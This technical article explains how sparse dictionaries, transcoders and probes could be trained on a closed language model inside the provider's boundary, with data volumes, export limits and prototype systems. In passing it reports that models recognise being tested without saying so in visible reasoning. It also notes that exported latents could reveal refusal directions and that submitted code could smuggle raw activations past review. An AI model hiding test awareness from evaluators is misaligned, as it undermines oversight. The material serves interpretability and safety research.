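# Training Sparse Dictionaries and Probes on a Closed Model Without Exporting Its Activations

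## Sparse dictionaries, transcoders and probes, and why they need a model's activations

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes are small networks that researchers train on a large language model's internal activations to find out what the model represents while it processes text. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to break neural networks into parts a person can understand. Activations are the vectors of numbers a model computes between its input and its output. The two groups with ready access to them are companies that study their own models and outsiders who study models whose weights anyone can download.

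A closed model is one whose weights only its provider holds. Outsiders send it text and get text back. At best, as *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) points out, the interface also returns log-probabilities for a few likely next tokens, and the providers of the Claude and GPT-5 families withhold even those.

An outsider can study an open model instead and hope that the findings carry over to the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues tested how well this works on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They recorded each model's confidence in its answer, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how the confidence changed. The median squared correlation between open and closed models was 0.67 for the confidence itself and 0.40 for the changes. Models that give the same answer often rely on different sentences to reach it. The test compares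 only behaviour, because outsiders cannot compare the internals, but the results offer little support for explaining a closed model by studying an open one.

Evaluators have a more pressing reason to want a closed model's own activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and do not always say so in their visible reasoning. It cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, in which this awareness appeared in written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, while probes and a tool that turns activations into words detected unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asks for access to intermediate activations and expects the work could be done in protected, isolated environments.

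The provider's boundary consists of the machines and access rules within which the weights and activations stay. In principle, a provider could train the tool inside that boundary, on text and settings that the researcher chooses, and hand over only the finished tool. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse autoencoders that Anthropic's staff trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model then in commercial use. They published many of the results but withheld the model's size. This is a precedent for a provider training the tool itself, but not for doing so at an outside researcher's request, since none commissioned this training.

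### What there is to read inside a model

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. It then applies a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites what was there. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, each layer performs two additions:

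x_mid = x_pre + attention output

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The residual stream is the running vector x, which each part reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token, either in the residual stream or at the input or output of an MLP. A 1,000-token document in a 40-layer model therefore yields 40,000 residual-stream activations, one per token per layer.

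The individual numbers in an activation seldom mean anything by themselves, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. To explain this, Templeton and colleagues hypothesize that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that they fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. If that is right, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and the task is to recover that list.

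### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list by rebuilding activations from a few of its entries. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which documents a large public suite of these tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models, give the standard form:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns an activation x of d numbers into a list f(x) of M numbers, where M is much larger than d. The function σ sets most of the M numbers to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the decoder sums these directions, weighted by f(x), to give the reconstruction x̂. A latent is one entry of f(x) together with its encoder row and decoder column, and it is active on a token when that entry is above zero. McDougall and colleagues reserve "feature" for the concept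 a latent may represent, which is a useful distinction because the match between the two is never certain.

Several choices of σ are in use. ReLU zeroes negative numbers, TopK keeps the K largest and zeroes the rest, and JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and zeroes it otherwise. With JumpReLU the training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the active latents. The coefficient λ sets the price of each one. Earlier SAEs, including those of Templeton and colleagues, penalised the total size of the latents' values instead, which has the side effect of pushing those values too low.

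A small example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activation is x = (3.1, 3.9) and four latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Each encoder row equals its latent's direction, all biases are zero and every latent has a threshold of 4. The encoder computes 3.1, 3.9, −3.1 and 4.98. Only the last exceeds the threshold, so f(x) = (0, 0, 0, 4.98), and the decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.988, 3.984). The squared error is about 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the one active latent adds a penalty of 0.1, so the loss is about 0.12.

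Lowering the first two thresholds to 3 and raising the fourth to 5 leaves the first two latents active. They reconstruct x exactly but incur a penalty of 0.2. Training therefore favours the slightly inaccurate reconstruction that uses one latent over the exact one that uses two. Without the penalty, training would favour exact reconstructions, and because M exceeds d, there would be infinitely many of them, few of them readable.

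The SAE's dictionary consists of all its learned parameters (encoder, decoder, biases and thresholds). That is 26 numbers in the toy case and 2Md + 2M + d in general. The largest dictionary trained by Templeton and colleagues had about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the dictionary's reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest is error, and nobody can rule out in advance that it contains something of interest.

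### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model. It does not describe how an MLP layer gets from its input to its output, and Dunefsky and colleagues wanted a tool for that. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. With x now the input to the MLP, the loss becomes

L = ‖MLP(x) − (W_dec f(x) + b_dec)‖² + sparsity penalty

A transcoder has a harder task than an SAE. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that a transcoder has to approximate a nonlinear function between two different spaces, while an SAE receives its target as its input and only has to find a sparse code for it.

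Transcoders let researchers map how latents in different layers connect. Suppose latent A in one layer's transcoder and latent B in a later layer's are active on the same token. The direct contribution of A to B is A's value multiplied by the dot product of A's decoder direction with B's encoder row. The dot product does not depend on the text, so it describes the connection in general, and anyone who holds the two dictionaries can compute it without running the model. This is useful when the model is closed, but other calculations need weights that an outsider doesn't have. Dunefsky and colleagues also calculated which tokens directly excite a latent, and in the small open model GPT-2 they found one that responds to Polish-looking surname endings such as "owsky" and "kowski". That calculation uses the model's table of token vectors, and tracing a connection through attention uses the attention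 weights.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a shortcut to the design. Their skip transcoder computes

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + W_skip x + b_dec

where W_skip is a full d-by-d matrix. The reason is that a few active latents can only express a simple, low-rank map from input to output, whereas a real MLP has a large component that is close to an ordinary linear map. W_skip takes care of that component, and the latents are left with the rest. In tests on open models of up to about 2 billion parameters, skip transcoders reduced the damage from swapping the tool in for the real layer, with no loss in how readable the latents were. The extra matrix is also a direct linear summary of what the provider's layer does, which a cautious provider might notice.

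Models often spread one feature over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then finds it several times over. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder to deal with this. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′, summed over ℓ′ = 1, …, ℓ

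Here a^ℓ′ holds the latents that read at layer ℓ′. Training fits all the layers together, minimizing the reconstruction error summed over layers plus a sparsity penalty. The latents at each layer need a separate decoder matrix for that layer and for every later one, so the number of matrices grows with the square of the depth. The smaller of the two models that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 MLP layers and therefore needs 153 matrices. They replaced the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder and ran the resulting "replacement model" as a more interpretable proxy for the original.

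### Probes

A probe is a much smaller thing. It is a classifier, usually linear, that takes an activation and estimates whether one chosen property is present:

P(property | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

A linear probe consists of a vector w of length d and a number b, so it has d + 1 parameters. The simplest way to compute w is to take the average activation on examples with the property and subtract the average on examples without it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained probes to flag tokens that are part of someone's personal information.

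Probes and SAEs differ most in what the researcher must know beforehand. A probe detects one property, which someone must define with labelled examples. An SAE is trained without labels, and its latents may correspond to things nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues use this argument to justify the extra effort of training dictionaries. In a few case studies, they also built probe directions from the same handful of examples they had used to pick out a latent. They could not interpret those directions, and most of them failed to steer the model, though having so few examples put the probes at a disadvantage.

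### What the training process has to touch

For all of these tools the language model stays frozen while the small network trains. The demands on it still vary a good deal.

| Tool | Input during training | Target | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activations at one point | The same activations | Forward runs only |
| Transcoder, skip transcoder | MLP inputs at one layer | That layer's MLP outputs | Forward runs, with inputs and outputs in matched pairs |
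| Cross-layer transcoder | Residual stream at every layer | MLP outputs at every layer | Forward runs that capture all layers for the same token |
| End-to-end finetuning of an SAE or transcoder | As for the tool concerned | As for the tool, plus the model's own next-token probabilities | Gradients through the model |
| Linear probe | Activations on labelled text | The labels | Forward runs only |

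McDougall and colleagues finetuned some of their dictionaries end to end in a short extra phase. They inserted the dictionary's reconstruction into the running model, compared the next-token probabilities with and without it, and adjusted the dictionary to reduce both that difference and the reconstruction error. This required sending gradients back through the layers above the dictionary. Stored activations are not enough to compute those gradients, so this phase has to run on machines that hold the model's weights.

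The other methods could in principle work from a stored file, but they do not require one. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, streamed text through a frozen model, held the activations briefly in a buffer, used each selected one once and refilled the buffer. They used open models, but the procedure does not require them, and it suits a provider who would rather not store activations on disk.

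### Why rare features demand so much data

Dictionaries need far more activations than probes, typically hundreds of millions to billions, and the main reason is simple probability. A dictionary cannot learn a direction that never turns up in its training data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, put it this way: if a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens, a sample of U independent activations contains no instance of it with probability

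(1 − p)^U

which is close to e^(−pU) when p is small. Take a feature that occurs on one token in a million. A sample of one million activations misses it altogether with probability 0.37. With five million the chance falls to 0.7%, but the expected number of sightings is still only five, which is not much from which to learn a direction and a threshold. If training needed a thousand sightings, the sample would have to contain a billion activations. Passing over the same sample repeatedly gives the training process more practice on the features already in it and, as Koriagin and colleagues note, cannot introduce an absent one.

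Koriagin and colleagues offer the formula as motivation, not a guarantee. Real activations are not independent, because a topic that appears once in a document tends to appear again. If the one-in-a-million feature always comes in bursts of ten, five million activations contain half a burst on average, and the chance of missing the feature rises from 0.7% to about 61%. Drawing a few tokens from each of many more documents lowers that chance, but shuffling does not help if the sample still contains whole documents.

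In Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, Templeton and colleagues found the pattern this argument predicts. The model could name every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the more often a word occurred in text, the more likely it was to have its own latent, and larger dictionaries covered rarer words. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with around a billion working latents. If each latent also takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the training data must grow in proportion to the dictionary. The SAE's training text closely resembled the model's, so the result doesn't show whether a rare word lacks a latent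 because it was rare in the SAE's training text or in the model's.

In the formula, p is the frequency in the text the researcher uses. A researcher looking for signs of deception, or of a model noticing that it is being tested, can raise p by choosing text with many such cases, so having no control over the text is a substantial disadvantage.

### Two questions for a closed model

A provider that lets outsiders commission such work has to set an export budget, the amount of data that may leave its boundary for a research project. Providers already limit outgoing data for other reasons. Anthropic listed controls on outgoing bandwidth among the security measures it introduced in May 2025. According to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, these controls are meant to prevent anyone from stealing the entire model weights. There is no mention of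 research allowances, but a research export would have to pass through similar controls.

Stored activations for a large training run can fill several terabytes, and the total grows with every token. A dictionary's size depends only on M and d, regardless of how many activations it was trained on. This difference in size is the reason to train the dictionary where the activations are, though two questions remain open.

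One question is whether the training can happen inside the provider's boundary and still be useful to a researcher outside it. The researcher has to choose the text, notice when a run has gone wrong and trust that the provider ran what it promised to run. Even a finished SAE or probe needs the model's activations on any new text, so either the provider keeps running the tool on request or the researcher is limited to what can be learned from the dictionary alone.

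The other question is what the exported result reveals. A transcoder is by design an approximate copy of part of the provider's model. A list of latents might show an attacker which directions the model's refusals depend on, and the text samples that researchers use to label latents come from somebody's data. Few public studies have tested either question on a closed model. Most of the evidence comes from open models, where researchers can check a tool against the weights of the model it was trained on.

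## Measurements of how much activation data training takes

Google DeepMind built the largest publicly documented collections of activations to train dictionaries for its open Gemma models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on three sizes of Gemma 2. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens of text, those of a million latents on 16 billion, and the sizes in between on 8 billion. They saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations to disk. A pebibyte is about 1.13 petabytes, a tebibyte (TiB) is about 1.10 terabytes, and a gibibyte (GiB) is about 1.07 gigabytes.

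Most of that volume comes from recording activations at so many places in the models. Lieberum and colleagues recorded three places in every layer of two models, one with 26 layers and one with 42, for a total of about 17 PiB. A dictionary for one place in one layer needs less than 1% of that. In the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 billion activations from one such place take up about 100 TiB at four bytes per number.

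They kept the data so that they could retrain with different sparsity settings. By their calculation, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the model over the text again. They expected generating activations during training to make sense for a team that is short of disk space or knows its settings in advance. Training one SAE on the 9-billion-parameter model without waiting for data requires reading more than 1 GiB per second, or over 90 terabytes a day. A live stream of activations to a researcher elsewhere would have to match that rate.

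For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of activation data, nearly five times as much, and trained over a trillion parameters in total. That is more than twenty times the combined size of the five Gemma 3 models they covered, which have about 44 billion parameters, partly because the suite offers several widths and sparsity levels for the same location in a model. The technical paper lists cross-layer transcoders, whose parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

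### How far repetition can replace fresh data

Google DeepMind chose to use these totals, which may be more than an SAE needs. To measure how much an SAE needs, Koriagin and colleagues separated two quantities that usually rise together: U, the number of distinct activations in the training sample, and N, the number of activations the SAE processes during training, counting repeats. They stored U activations and cycled through them until the SAE had processed N.

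All the main runs used activations from layer 15 of the open model Llama-3.1 8B on ordinary web text, with 32 latents active on an average token. Koriagin and colleagues tried three values of N (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion), four dictionary sizes and eight values of U for each combination, for 96 runs in all. The runs ranged from a single pass over all the activations to 128 passes over a sample 128 times smaller. They tested each SAE on a million unseen activations and measured explained variance, the share of the variation in those activations that the SAE's reconstructions account for.

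Dictionaries trained on very small samples did badly. With N at 128 million, a 16k dictionary (one with about 16,000 latents) explained 58% of the variance when trained on 1 million distinct activations and 64% when trained on 128 million. But the variance explained levelled off long before the sample reached its full size. For N at 1.28 billion, the table gives the smallest sample that came within half a percentage point of the best result.

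| Dictionary size | Best explained variance | Smallest sufficient sample | Reduction in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k latents | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 times |
| 32k | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 times |
| 64k | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 times |
| 128k | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 times |

Every dictionary size tested needed about 1,200 distinct activations per latent, so doubling the dictionary doubles the sample it needs. Because the tested sample sizes differ by factors of two, each true threshold could be anywhere from half the value in its row to the full value.

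To predict results for other settings, Koriagin and colleagues borrowed a formula from work on training language models with repeated text. It converts U activations, repeated R = N/U − 1 times after the first pass, into an equivalent number of fresh ones:

N_eff = U × [1 + s × (1 − e^(−R/s))]

The formula follows from assuming that the value of each repeat decays exponentially. The constant s sets how quickly this happens. While R is well below s, repeated activations count almost as much as new ones. When R is far above s, further passes add almost nothing and N_eff levels off at U × (1 + s). Larger dictionaries tolerate less repetition, and the fitted scale is

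s = 103.3 × D^(−0.526)

where D is the number of latents. Explained variance then follows

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)

in which the first subtraction is the cost of having too few latents and the second the cost of having too little data. These constants reproduce the measurements when D is in thousands and N_eff in millions.

With a sample of 20 million activations and 64 passes, the 1.28 billion presentations are equivalent to about 465 million fresh activations for the 16k dictionary, where s is about 24, but only about 180 million for the 128k dictionary, where s is about 8. The formula is conservative here. It predicts that the 16k dictionary loses 0.009 in explained variance by learning from the small sample, but the measured loss was below 0.005. In six of the twelve combinations of N and dictionary size, the formula gives a sample size one step larger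 than the measurements do, and in the other six the two agree.

The flattening also appeared in an early and a late layer of the same model, in three sizes of Qwen3, and with other rules for choosing the active latents. For a 32k dictionary and N at 640 million, Python code and web text each needed 40 million distinct activations, and mathematical text needed 80 million. Halving the tolerance doubled the required sample for three of the four dictionary sizes.

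This could save a provider computation as well as storage, since it runs the large model over U tokens instead of N. By a rough count, reaching layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B takes about 7 billion arithmetic operations per token, and one training step of a 16k dictionary takes about 0.8 billion. Replaying 20 million activations 64 times would cut the total by a factor of nearly nine. For a much larger model, where the forward pass takes most of the computation, the factor would be closer to 64. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

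The evidence has limits. Each of the 96 results comes from a single training run, so there are no error bars. Sparsity stayed fixed throughout the main experiment. The largest dictionary had 128,000 latents, while the largest that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. At 1,200 activations per latent, a dictionary that size would need about 40 billion activations, but nobody has checked whether the ratio holds at this scale.

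The reliance on explained variance matters more, because explained variance would hardly change if the SAE never learned a feature that occurs on one token in a million. A researcher looking for something rare should therefore treat these sample sizes as minimums. Koriagin and colleagues also ran other tests of quality, with mixed results. Scores for how well a language model could describe the latents stayed high throughout, but for all three dictionary sizes tested they came close to their best only at two to four times the recommended sample. A measure of whether one latent captures a whole concept got worse with more varied data for two of the three sizes.

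### Whether less data yields the same latents

Ghosh and colleagues applied a stricter test by checking whether an SAE trained on less data learns the same latents as one trained on more. They trained four kinds of SAE on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The gap in reconstruction between these SAEs and the reference was modest at 5 million activations and had nearly closed at 25 million. Other standard measures, such as how well a latent's description predicts when it will be active, showed no consistent trend as the amount of data increased.

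To compare the latents, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent of the smaller run with one in the reference to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. In one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents were shared at 5 million activations, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. An SAE of the older ReLU design had a higher percentage at each size, reaching 47.3%.

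The two pairings agreed on a partner far more often, for 67% of the first SAE's latents at 5 million and 83% at 50 million. This agreement is weak evidence that paired latents have similar meanings. In one ReLU example from the 5-million run, a latent for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code formatting. By contrast, both latents in a closely aligned pair responded to comparative adjectives.

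This result can be consistent with Koriagin and colleagues' finding that 20 to 160 million activations were enough, because the two groups measured different things and two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well from different lists of directions. Some of the gap may also come from the training procedure. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed across sample sizes, but also that they used each selected activation once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations used once are enough for only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference. If the small runs were that short, the low match rates reflect too little training as well as too little data. Koriagin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by holding N constant.

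It is also unclear how high the match rate could go. Earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, which Ghosh and colleagues cite, found that SAEs trained on identical data learn substantially different latents when they start from different random values. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of the data and on all of it will converge on the same latents as the data grows, but the proof assumes that there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, and that training finds it. Neither is certain for a real language model. It therefore makes sense to train a second dictionary and see whether latent number 2,782 reappears before writing about it as a fact about the model. Inside a provider's boundary, this doubles the training work, and if the provider runs the comparison, the only extra export is a table of similarities.

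Ghosh and colleagues compared training on random samples of activations with training on samples chosen to lie as far apart as possible in activation space. Training on the spread-out samples produced latents that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstructions. The spread-out samples also overrepresent unusually long activation vectors. At 5 million activations, their average length was 29% above that of the full stream. Selecting such a sample requires looking at all the activations first, so a provider would have to do it before anything left the boundary.

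### How large each file is

A token ID fits in four bytes. The token's activation at one layer of Llama-3.1 8B is 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, or 8 KiB, so each recorded layer takes about 2,000 times as much space as the token IDs. The researcher can send the whole 1.28-billion-token training text into the boundary as a file of about 5 gigabytes, but its activations from a single layer fill 9.54 TiB.

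A dictionary with M latents and width d holds 2Md + 2M + d numbers. With 16,384 latents and a width of 4,096, that is about 134 million numbers, or 256 MiB at two bytes each. The other sizes are calculated the same way.

| Item, for Llama-3.1 8B | Size | Relative to the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from one layer, 1.28 billion tokens | 9.54 TiB | about 650 times |
| Reduced sample for a 128k dictionary | 1.19 TiB | about 80 times |
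| Reduced sample for a 16k dictionary | 152.6 GiB | about 10 times |
| 128k dictionaries for all 32 layers | about 64 GiB | about 4 times |
| The model's weights | about 15 GiB | 1 |
| 16k dictionaries for all 32 layers | about 8 GiB | about half |
| One 128k dictionary | about 2 GiB | 13% |
| One 16k dictionary | about 256 MiB | under 2% |

The reduced samples save storage, but they are still raw activations, and each is about 600 times as large as the dictionary it trains. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's width, because the sizes of the sample and the dictionary are both proportional to it.

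Transcoders need more data per token than SAEs. A single-layer transcoder trains on matched inputs and outputs, which doubles the volume to about 19 TiB. A cross-layer transcoder needs both for all 32 layers at once, or 64 vectors per token, which comes to about 610 TiB for the full text. The reduced samples might lower these figures too, but Koriagin and colleagues tested only SAEs.

A full set of large dictionaries, one for each layer, is bigger than the model it describes. For Llama-3.1 8B, the set exceeds the size of the model once each dictionary has more than about 31,000 latents, which is small by current standards. At 128k latents per dictionary, the set is over four times the size of the weights. A request for "only the dictionaries" is therefore not always modest. One layer's dictionary is a small file, but researchers who want to trace a computation through the whole model need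 close to the complete set.

### Why the training cannot straddle the boundary

One compromise might be to keep the model with the provider and the dictionary with the researcher. The provider would run the model on a batch of text, compute the gradient, which indicates how the dictionary should change, and send only that to the researcher. The researcher would update the dictionary and send it back for the next batch.

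Sending out gradients instead of activations is impractical because it would export about eight times as much data. The gradient contains one number for every parameter in the dictionary, so it is as large as the dictionary, which is 268 megabytes for the 16k dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations, so 1.28 billion activations make 312,500 batches. Sending out one gradient per batch would total about 84 terabytes, compared with 10.5 terabytes for the activations. The provider would also have to receive a similar volume of updated dictionaries.

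The ratio of gradient traffic to activation traffic is generally close to 2M/B, where M is the number of latents and B the batch size. For a 128k dictionary it is 64, and the gradients come to about 670 terabytes. Larger batches reduce the traffic, but the 16k dictionary would need batches of about 33,000 for its gradients to take no more data than the activations, and the SAE would get an eighth as many updates. Replaying a smaller sample doesn't help, because every pass produces new gradients. Combining full gradients also requires a lot of data transfer inside a data centre, so Lieberum and colleagues recommend splitting batches across as few groups of chips as practical.

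The gradients would also reveal activations. The gradient for a latent's encoder row is a weighted sum of the activations on which that latent was active. If the latent was active on only one token in the batch, the gradient is a scaled copy of that token's activation. With 32 latents active per token, a latent in the 16k dictionary is active on eight tokens per batch on average, but rare latents will often be active on just one.

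Training therefore has to happen entirely on the provider's side, though the provider can send out occasional copies of the dictionary if the researcher wants to watch progress. Saving a copy of the 16k dictionary every 10,000 steps produces 31 files totaling only about 8 gigabytes, and a log of reconstruction error and active latents takes up almost no space.

### Limits on outbound data

Whether a provider's network would let such files through depends on limits that providers do not publish, though Anthropic has explained the purpose of its own. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls on outgoing bandwidth as preliminary, and as more unusual and experimental than the other measures it lists. Anthropic reasoned that because weights are large, a low enough limit would make it very difficult to remove them before someone noticed, even for an attacker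 who had broken into much of the system. Anthropic also said that it might eventually have to move weights to airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Researchers would then need a separate way to get exported files out of the network.

The controls have stayed in place since. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable security measures and described the size of its model weights as "multi-terabyte". The August 2026 edition lists them again, but with caveats on six of the ten measures redacted and no indication of which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Neither the 2025 document nor the February report gives a rate. The omission is presumably deliberate, since Anthropic says the redactions in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* are partly meant to keep details of current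 protections from attackers.

Suppose a provider has 2 terabytes of weights and wants stealing them to take at least 100 days. It must then keep total outbound traffic to at most 20 gigabytes a day. At that rate, using the sizes for Llama-3.1 8B, exporting one 16k dictionary would take about 20 minutes, and one 128k dictionary would take under three hours. The 32-layer suite would take three and a half days, and the reduced sample of activations for a 16k dictionary would take just over eight days. The full set of activations from one layer would take almost a year and a half, and the gradients for split training would take more than eleven years. A model with 2 terabytes of weights would be wider than Llama-3.1 8B, and all of these times grow in proportion to width. Even at four times the width, a single 128k dictionary would take only about ten hours.

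So a limit strict enough to protect the weights could still let a provider release individual dictionaries, although each release would use up part of an allowance meant to make theft visible. Anthropic's 2025 document lists reducing the exceptions to its controls as a next step, and a standing research channel would add one. A complete suite of dictionaries is harder to accommodate. If the provider set aside 64 GiB for the dictionaries of a 15 GiB model, that would be enough to send out the weights four times over. File size would then no longer distinguish research from theft, and the provider would have to inspect the files' contents.

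## Working prototypes of training inside the provider's boundary

There seems to be no public case of outside researchers training a dictionary on a closed model, either with their own code or by commissioning the provider. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Private arrangements may exist, though. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports that many evaluators get direct access to weights for purposes such as activation probing, but usually only when they have close ties to the provider, for example as its employees.

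Most of the parts exist, mainly as systems that run on open models. These systems can show that a step works, but not that it protects the model's weights, because those weights are already public.

### From request to release

Suppose a researcher wants a 16k SAE for a closed model with a width of 4,096, the same as Llama-3.1 8B. They first choose a layer, a sparsity setting and a training text. If the provider does not disclose how many layers the model has, the researcher can ask for "the layer halfway up."

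The provider runs the frozen model over the text and copies out the activation at that layer for every token. For an SAE, the run can stop at that layer. The copies go into a buffer in memory, and the training code draws from it at random. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and have similar activations, so a batch taken in order would skew the dictionary towards that document's topic. A buffer of one million activations takes about 8 gigabytes at this width, which fits in memory next to the model.

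For each batch, the training code computes the reconstruction, the loss and the gradient, then adjusts the dictionary. Adam, the usual method for making these adjustments, keeps two running averages for every parameter. At four bytes per number, the parameters, gradient and both averages take up about 2 gigabytes of memory for a 16k dictionary and about 17 gigabytes for a 128k dictionary. Either is a small addition on a machine that already holds a large model.

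The training code can then check the dictionary's quality by measuring reconstruction error on unseen text, counting the active latents and looking for latents that never activate. It can also replace the real activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the model's predictions become, which requires the model to be running. Finally, the provider reviews the dictionary file and releases it.

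Three public systems cover parts of this work. NNsight is a Python library for experiments on a model's internals, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, runs NNsight experiments on models it hosts. Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines, lets users train add-ons to hosted models. vLLM-lens, from the UK AI Security Institute, copies activations out of a model while it answers requests. Two groups have also run relevant tests in enclaves, hardware-isolated computing environments that hide their contents and can prove which code ran. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested the open model GLM-5.1, and Google and several partners tested the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

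| Step | Closest public demonstration | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the layer and text | NDIF's users name the layer and supply the text | Open |
| Forward passes | NDIF and vLLM-lens copy activations as the model runs; Pour Demain did this in an enclave | Open |
| Buffer | Ghosh and colleagues, on open models | Open |
| Optimisation and quality checks | Templeton and colleagues, as the provider's own staff | Closed |
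| Review | None for a dictionary file; in the Gemini test, the outside evaluator accepted the setup beforehand | Closed |
| Release of a trained file | Tinker's users download what they have trained | Open |

### Submitted code as a restricted graph

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for researchers to run their own experiments on a model without holding a copy of it. The researcher writes what looks like ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard neural network library. NNsight records the code without running it and turns it into a graph of operations. Some connections carry values from the model into the researcher's operations, and others carry results back. The combined graph of model and experiment must not contain a loop, so an experiment can use values from layer 10 to change layer 20, but not the reverse within the same pass.

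NDIF receives the graph, inserts it into a model already in memory and runs the two together. It sends back only the values the researcher marked for saving. For an SAE, the graph would take the activation at the chosen layer, compute the reconstruction and its error, and update the dictionary, all on NDIF's machines. The researcher would save the finished dictionary and perhaps a log.

NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list gradients and training loops among the things users can express. But they benchmarked a smaller job, activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. They used 32 prompts and open models of up to 66 billion parameters. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, NDIF was faster than loading the model on demand on a cluster machine. It was also much faster at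 patching than Petals, a service that sends activations to the user's computer to be modified and then returned. These results are a reason to run the computation next to the model even when its activations don't need to be kept private.

NDIF blocks direct access to the model's parameters and accepts only operations on an approved list, which keeps people who share a model from interfering with each other's work. Users can still save raw activations, which don't need protecting on an open model. A closed provider would need a further limit. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposed capping outgoing bandwidth so that stealing a very large model would take all users' combined allowance for many months or years. Anthropic later introduced similar controls. Legitimate users could manage with small downloads because their computations would run inside the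 provider's boundary. NDIF's initial service hosts only open models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider the design technically feasible for companies that need to keep their weights secret and encourage commercial providers to adopt it.

Allowing only approved operations is much safer than letting outsiders run any program, but it does not prevent them from copying activations instead of training a dictionary. A 16k dictionary has room for 32,768 raw activations, one in each encoder row and decoder column. Code that copies them there uses the same additions and assignments as training code, and the resulting file has the right shape and size. To detect copying, a reviewer would have to read the submitted graph, or at least check that the file reconstructs unseen activations well, which a file of copied activations probably would not do.

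Closed providers already let their own staff do this kind of work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, an internal Anthropic system for inspecting and modifying models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. Letting users run arbitrary code also requires a level of trust that an outside researcher would not have.

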